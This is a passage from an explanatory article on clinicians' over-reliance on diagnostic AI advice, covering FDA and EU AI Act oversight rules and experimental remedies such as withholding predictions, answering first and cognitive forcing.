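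Recording that first judgement takes extra time, and many tools show their answer as soon as the image opens. In some studies of the older mammography software, radiologists did record a reading without the marks, then another immediately afterwards with them. One study did this for 5,016 screening mammograms over 26 months. But like other two-step procedures, this one is bad at detecting the cancers that software causes readers to miss.

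A hospital could measure clinicians' unaided accuracy, without asking anyone for two answers, by hiding the AI's output for a random sample of patients. It would still need to record that output so that it could compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI on the cases the AI got wrong.

Even then, somebody has to establish the right diagnosis. The patient in the opening example, falsely diagnosed with pneumonia, would take the antibiotics and feel well, and the record would appear to show a successful treatment. Missed cancers are discovered more reliably, but often only after a year or more. Cancer registries made the mammography studies possible, and few other diagnoses have comparable registries.

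Patient outcomes can show that a tool does harm without showing why. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. Clinicians might have followed incorrect alerts, or responded to correct ones with treatment that did not help.

### The American rule: reviewing the basis

Regulators have had to write rules without good evidence from practice. American law exempts some diagnostic software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the assumption that clinicians can check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

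1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document. In *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the regulatory consultancy Innolitics transcribes the version of 29 January 2026, which replaced one from 6 January.

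Under the first criterion, software that looks for disease on X-rays, mammograms or skin photographs remains a regulated device, whatever explanation it displays. The exemption matters more for language models that work from text. The FDA's examples include software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a clinician to review.

To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the required inputs, and how they built and tested the algorithm, according to the National Law Review. The software should also provide patient-specific information and identify what is unknown. From the general description, a doctor can learn that a tool is right 90% of the time, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. A warning that a test result is missing gives the doctor a more specific reason for doubt, so it is probably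 more useful against over-reliance.

The guidance also mentions automation bias. According to CITI Program, a training organisation, the FDA's view is that software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians lack time to review the basis for its recommendations. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. That citation is thin, but later experiments on clinicians give the FDA much better reasons for concern.

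Clinicians in those experiments still accepted wrong advice when they had time to review its basis, which is a different problem for the rule. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did this, and so did many of those who checked the skin-disease assistant's citations. Michigan Medicine presented the trial by Jabbour and colleagues as evidence against regulators' hopes that clinicians would spot flawed reasoning. The trial tests that general idea but not the exemption itself, because its models analysed X-rays and would have failed the first criterion.

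According to Cooley, the FDA's 2022 guidance expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation, but under the 2026 version the FDA accepts a single one if only one is clinically appropriate. GPT-4's ranked list misled radiologists more than its bare answers did, so this change may do less harm than one would expect, even though a list leaves the choice to the doctor.

Several reasonable arguments support the FDA's approach. Congress wrote the fourth criterion, which concerns what software is meant to do, not how often clinicians catch its errors. Doctors already consult textbooks and guidelines that no regulator has tested on readers. When software displays its sources, clinicians can check its answer against them, and assistants of this kind have improved average accuracy in experiments. Delaying them would also leave some patients without a correct diagnosis. These arguments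 support disclosure more strongly than they support the assumption that disclosure prevents over-reliance.

### The European rule: awareness and the power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to act on.

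These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among the products whose deadline has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation making this change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament says the deadline moved so that standards and support measures could be in place first.

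The arrangement could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that AI-enabled devices remain classified as high-risk, but that a December 2025 European Commission proposal would make medical device law their main framework.

Awareness looks like the weakest part of Article 14. In the earlier experiments, neither a warning video nor a 20-hour course stopped clinicians from following wrong advice. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues, without data, that pathologists who leave routine slides to an AI may gradually lose the skill they need to notice its errors. Article 14 relies on these same pathologists.

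There is better evidence for letting doctors override the AI. If a machine had carried out every recommendation in the simulated ward, all 76 unsafe ones would have reached a patient. The doctors would have stopped 63 of them, but also 29% of the safe ones. Even imperfect human oversight can therefore prevent a great deal of harm from extreme errors. It is likely to prevent less when the error is plausible, as with the chest X-rays on which readers rejected only about half of the AI's wrong answers.

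## Remedies other than explanation

Clinicians often accept plausible errors even when they can read the AI's reasons and overrule its answer. Designers can instead change which answers clinicians see, when they see them, or what they must do before seeing them. Each change may reduce the benefit of right advice as well as the harm from wrong advice.

### Withholding answers that may be wrong

In selective prediction, the AI withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation. They measure how clinicians and the AI each perform alone, then calculate how the pair would have performed if the clinicians had handled the withheld cases. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld an answer will perform exactly as well as they would with no AI.

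Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine American states. They used the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the team's earlier trial of heatmaps. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, or none of them, and clinicians decided whether to treat each condition. The AI made a separate prediction for each of the three conditions in every patient, 135 in total.

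Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw certain predictions replaced by a message that the model deferred to them. They first had to confirm they understood that this message did not mean the AI had predicted the condition was absent.

The researchers chose which predictions to hide by comparing them with the true diagnoses, which no real system could do. They hid 28, including about three correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. According to the main text, the 28 included every error, but the appendix gives an average accuracy of 91% for the predictions still shown, which would mean about ten errors remained. The table covers only the 28 hidden predictions.

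| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions recovered only 5 of the 12 points lost when clinicians saw the wrong ones. Unnecessary treatment returned to its unaided level, but clinicians still missed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do these patients more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

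Some clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the check beforehand. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn their attention. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the tool gives heart failure a high score but defers on pneumonia. A doctor might prescribe a diuretic, consider the breathlessness explained, and leave out the antibiotics.

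The size of the recovery is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from 40% to 69%, and the published tests compare each group with the unaided baseline, not with the other group. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the extra missed treatments in both groups. Physicians recovered only 2 of the 10 points they had lost, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered 13 of 18. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered all 9 points they had lost, even though they were more often physicians, so some of these differences are probably noise.

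A real tool would have to guess which of its answers are wrong, usually from its own confidence. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, g and l the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, and d the accuracy that clinicians lose when the tool defers. Showing the answer changes accuracy by q·g − (1 − q)·l on average, and withholding it changes accuracy by −d. Withholding is therefore better when

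q < (l − d) / (g + l)

For the hypothetical radiologist at the start, g is 10 points and l is 20. If deferring caused no loss, the tool should withhold any answer with less than a two-thirds chance of being right. If deferring caused a loss of 7 points, the gap between 62% and 55% in this study, the threshold would fall to 43%, so the tool should withhold only answers that are probably wrong.

Identifying those answers is difficult. Chapagai and colleagues tested a chest X-ray network whose confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69 at separating right findings from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. A tool with a score of about 0.7 might withhold 60% of its wrong answers while also withholding 30% of its right ones. If the invented tool did this, and deferring had no downside, the net gain would be 5.6 − 1.6 = 4 points, the same as from showing everything. A tool that hid every error and nothing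 else would gain 8 points.

### Who answers first

Another option is to show clinicians every AI answer, but only after they have committed to a diagnosis. The anchoring account predicts that this will make them less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice. However, average accuracy has sometimes been higher when clinicians saw the AI's answer first.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in Italy. In one, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart traces (ECGs) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps for the MRI scans and short texts for the ECGs. A cardiologist wrote the texts and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

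| Accuracy | Unaided | Reader first | Reader first, with explanation | AI first | AI first, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less experienced | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee scans, more experienced | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECGs, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECGs, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

In both studies, accuracy was significantly higher when participants saw the AI's output before answering. But in the knee study, this advantage came from the scans with heatmaps. Without heatmaps, readers who answered first did at least as well as those who saw the AI's output first.

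The ECG result is more striking. Even if the readers who saw the AI first had accepted all of its right answers, they must have correctly read about 40% of the cases it got wrong to reach 82% accuracy, so they weren't simply copying it. But each order had different readers, and those who saw the AI first never answered alone, so their accuracy without it is unknown.

Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for explanations that have no effect on accuracy or reduce it. The clearest example is the fall from 84% to 73% among less experienced knee readers, which left them less accurate than they were unaided. Each radiologist read different scans in each condition, so uneven difficulty may account for part of the fall. In both studies, explanations had no significant overall effect on accuracy, but they significantly lowered the resistance rate when readers had answered first,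 which is direct evidence that explanations can make clinicians give up right answers.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, separated right advice from wrong. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with a real AI that was 94% accurate. Eleven saw its output from the start, and eight answered first and could then revise. For the findings on which experts usually agree, the results were:

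| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Both differences could be due to chance, but they fit other results from the same experiment. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference was larger for non-urgent findings (76% against 65%) and almost absent for critical ones (67% against 65%).

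The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with it. The overall accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of these disagreements, so the radiologists resisted its errors mainly by ignoring it. They also rated it less useful. Answering first did not measurably lengthen the task, which removes a common objection to it.

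This is why the order that gives the highest average accuracy can differ from the one that best protects against wrong advice. In the table, showing the AI from the start raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so average accuracy rises whenever the AI is right more than 4/(2 + 4), or two-thirds, of the time. At 94%, the net gain is about 1.6 points, but radiologists do worse on every kind of case that the AI gets wrong. Even if each lost answer counted three times as much as each gained one, the AI would need to be right only about 86% of the time for the gains to match the losses.

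The gain and the loss can also cancel out. Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between putting the AI first and putting it second, despite signs of more deference when it came first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, found accuracy of 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%.

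Despite their own results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend asking for the clinician's answer first when a hospital introduces a tool, and again at regular intervals. The hospital could then see whether the AI was changing right answers to wrong ones and whether clinicians were losing skill. This seems a sensible way to use a procedure that may waste too much good advice if applied to every patient.

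### Making the user think

Cognitive forcing is any step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion and makes a person work on the problem. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs. One required users to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another delayed the suggestion by 30 seconds, and the third showed it only if users clicked a button.

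The 199 participants were American online workers, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI help.

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary displays, 27% with the forcing designs and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

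Overall accuracy was almost the same with ordinary displays (56%) and forcing (57%), and both were well above the 42% without AI. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, participants' accuracy on the rest was roughly 40% alone, 72% with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. On these estimates, forcing lowered accuracy by 5 points compared with ordinary displays when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. It would raise average accuracy only if the AI was right less than 19/(5 + 19), or about 79%, of the time. Many diagnostic tools are more accurate than that, so forcing would have to be justified by the severity of the errors it prevents.

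Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary displays and rated them slightly, but not significantly, lower on trust and preference. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit of forcing was somewhat greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. This may be encouraging for medicine, though clinicians may enjoy such thinking less at the end of a shift.

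Evidence from clinicians is less complete. Answering first, a version of this remedy, made the veterinary radiologists resist good advice as well as bad. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to click to see the AI's suggestion, as in the on-demand design, yet they were right only 28% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw suggestions automatically, so clicking may still have helped. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

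Designers could also encourage thought by making the advice less definite. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six complex patients, and a panel of experts had rated every possible choice. Some physicians saw a single recommendation, some two or three options to consider, and others options to avoid.

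Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with the single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 47.1% with no AI and 42.9% with options to avoid. The single recommendation was significantly better than options to avoid, but none of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no AI. Physicians shown options to avoid tended to reject good treatments when the AI wrongly listed them.

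The AI was weak on these cases, and physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time. The actual physicians did much better, partly by choosing a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with one clear proposal made physicians look at the patient again, whereas lists took up their attention. This result probably applies only partly to diagnosis, because a doctor who doubts a suggestion of pneumonia can't correct it by choosing a diagnosis one step away.

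### Helping clinicians judge the answer

Other remedies leave the AI's answer in place and try to help clinicians decide whether to believe it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed readers the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The readers then had to judge whether the new X-ray resembled those four. The method uses similar cases, as some explanations do, but it doesn't try to show how the AI reached its answer.

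Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, with the AI right on two-thirds of them.

| | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer with heatmap | Answer with example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| AI wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

The examples did not measurably improve accuracy when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice did not measurably reduce accuracy either, but physicians were right only 24% of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Each figure in the bottom row is also based on only about 69 decisions. Solomon and colleagues describe the method's overall accuracy as 70%, but that figure covers only the cases where the advice was right. Across all cases, accuracy was about 55%, compared with 52% when physicians saw only the AI's answer.

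The method probably works less well when the AI's advice is wrong. If the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for an enlarged heart, the reader sees four examples of enlarged hearts and none of fluid. Also showing examples of the main alternatives would allow a fairer comparison.

A simpler remedy is to ask clinicians to judge whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists included the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought each list included it.

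Those ten physicians got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They recognised 87 of 100 good lists but only 36 of 100 bad ones, so the question mostly prompted them to say yes. They diagnosed correctly more often when they had judged the list correctly (54.5% against 20.8%), but this doesn't show that judging the list helped, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list. The study also had no baseline for unaided diagnosis, so it cannot show how much harm the bad lists did.

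Clinicians might judge better if the tool showed how uncertain it was. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to an explanation made no significant difference. In the moles experiment by Xu and colleagues, lay people who saw the AI's confidence still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Showing confidence can help only if it is lower for wrong answers, and high confidence may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

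A more promising display uses other models' accuracy ratings to warn physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, half saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Each rating was the mean of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

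This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can help clinicians. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the published result combines cases with correct and incorrect advice, so physicians may also have done better or worse when the advice was correct. The trial had no group without AI, and it cannot show which cues worked.

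Planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is. If a researcher changes a sound recommendation into a wrong one, other good models will probably detect the error. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a misleading case, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the display would show a green light. Testing the display on natural errors would show how often this happens.

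### Gains given up and losses avoided

Four of these experiments allow estimates of the effects of advice, with and without the remedy, against an unaided baseline. In the table, the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the advice count as unaided, because they changed so few answers afterward.

| Remedy | Effect of right advice: ordinary display → remedy | Effect of wrong advice: ordinary display → remedy | Participants |
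|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding predictions (Jabbour and colleagues) | Little affected by design, since only about three right predictions were hidden | −12 → −7 points | 259 clinicians |
| Answering first (Fogliato and colleagues) | +2 → about 0 | −4 → about 0 | 19 veterinary radiologists |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | +32 → +27 | −41 → −22 | 199 online workers |
| Example images (Solomon and colleagues) | +19 → +24 | +3 → +3 | 69 physicians |

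The remedies in the table cannot be ranked because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. Cognitive forcing avoided the largest loss from wrong advice, 19 points, but it is the only remedy in the table that the researchers did not test on people trained for the task. Withholding seems to have little downside mainly because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong.

### Training on known failures

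Clinicians might also catch more errors if they knew where a particular tool tends to fail. For example, a pathologist who had learned that a model misses cancers beneath a normal surface would know which slides to read twice. General lessons about AI, such as the 20-hour course in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and the warning video for radiologists, have not stopped clinicians from following wrong advice. Neither experiment tested teaching clinicians the specific errors of the tool they were using.

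Warning clinicians about a tool's known failures can work only if the failures follow a pattern they can recognise, and an update to the model may change that pattern. A warning can also lead clinicians to ignore good advice. If the tool is right on 80% of the cases that resemble its known failures, the hypothetical radiologist would still do better on average by using it for those cases, because using it helps whenever its accuracy is above two-thirds. Clinicians would therefore have to learn to check the tool's advice more carefully in such cases rather than ignore it.

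The first examples clinicians see may also affect how much they trust the AI. Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions, and Cabitza and colleagues began their ECG study with five cases in which both the advice and the explanation were right. These cases may have taught readers to trust the AI before its first mistake. A trial could give one group only practice cases that the AI gets right and another group a mix that includes its typical errors, then compare the groups' adoption and resistance rates on the same new patients.
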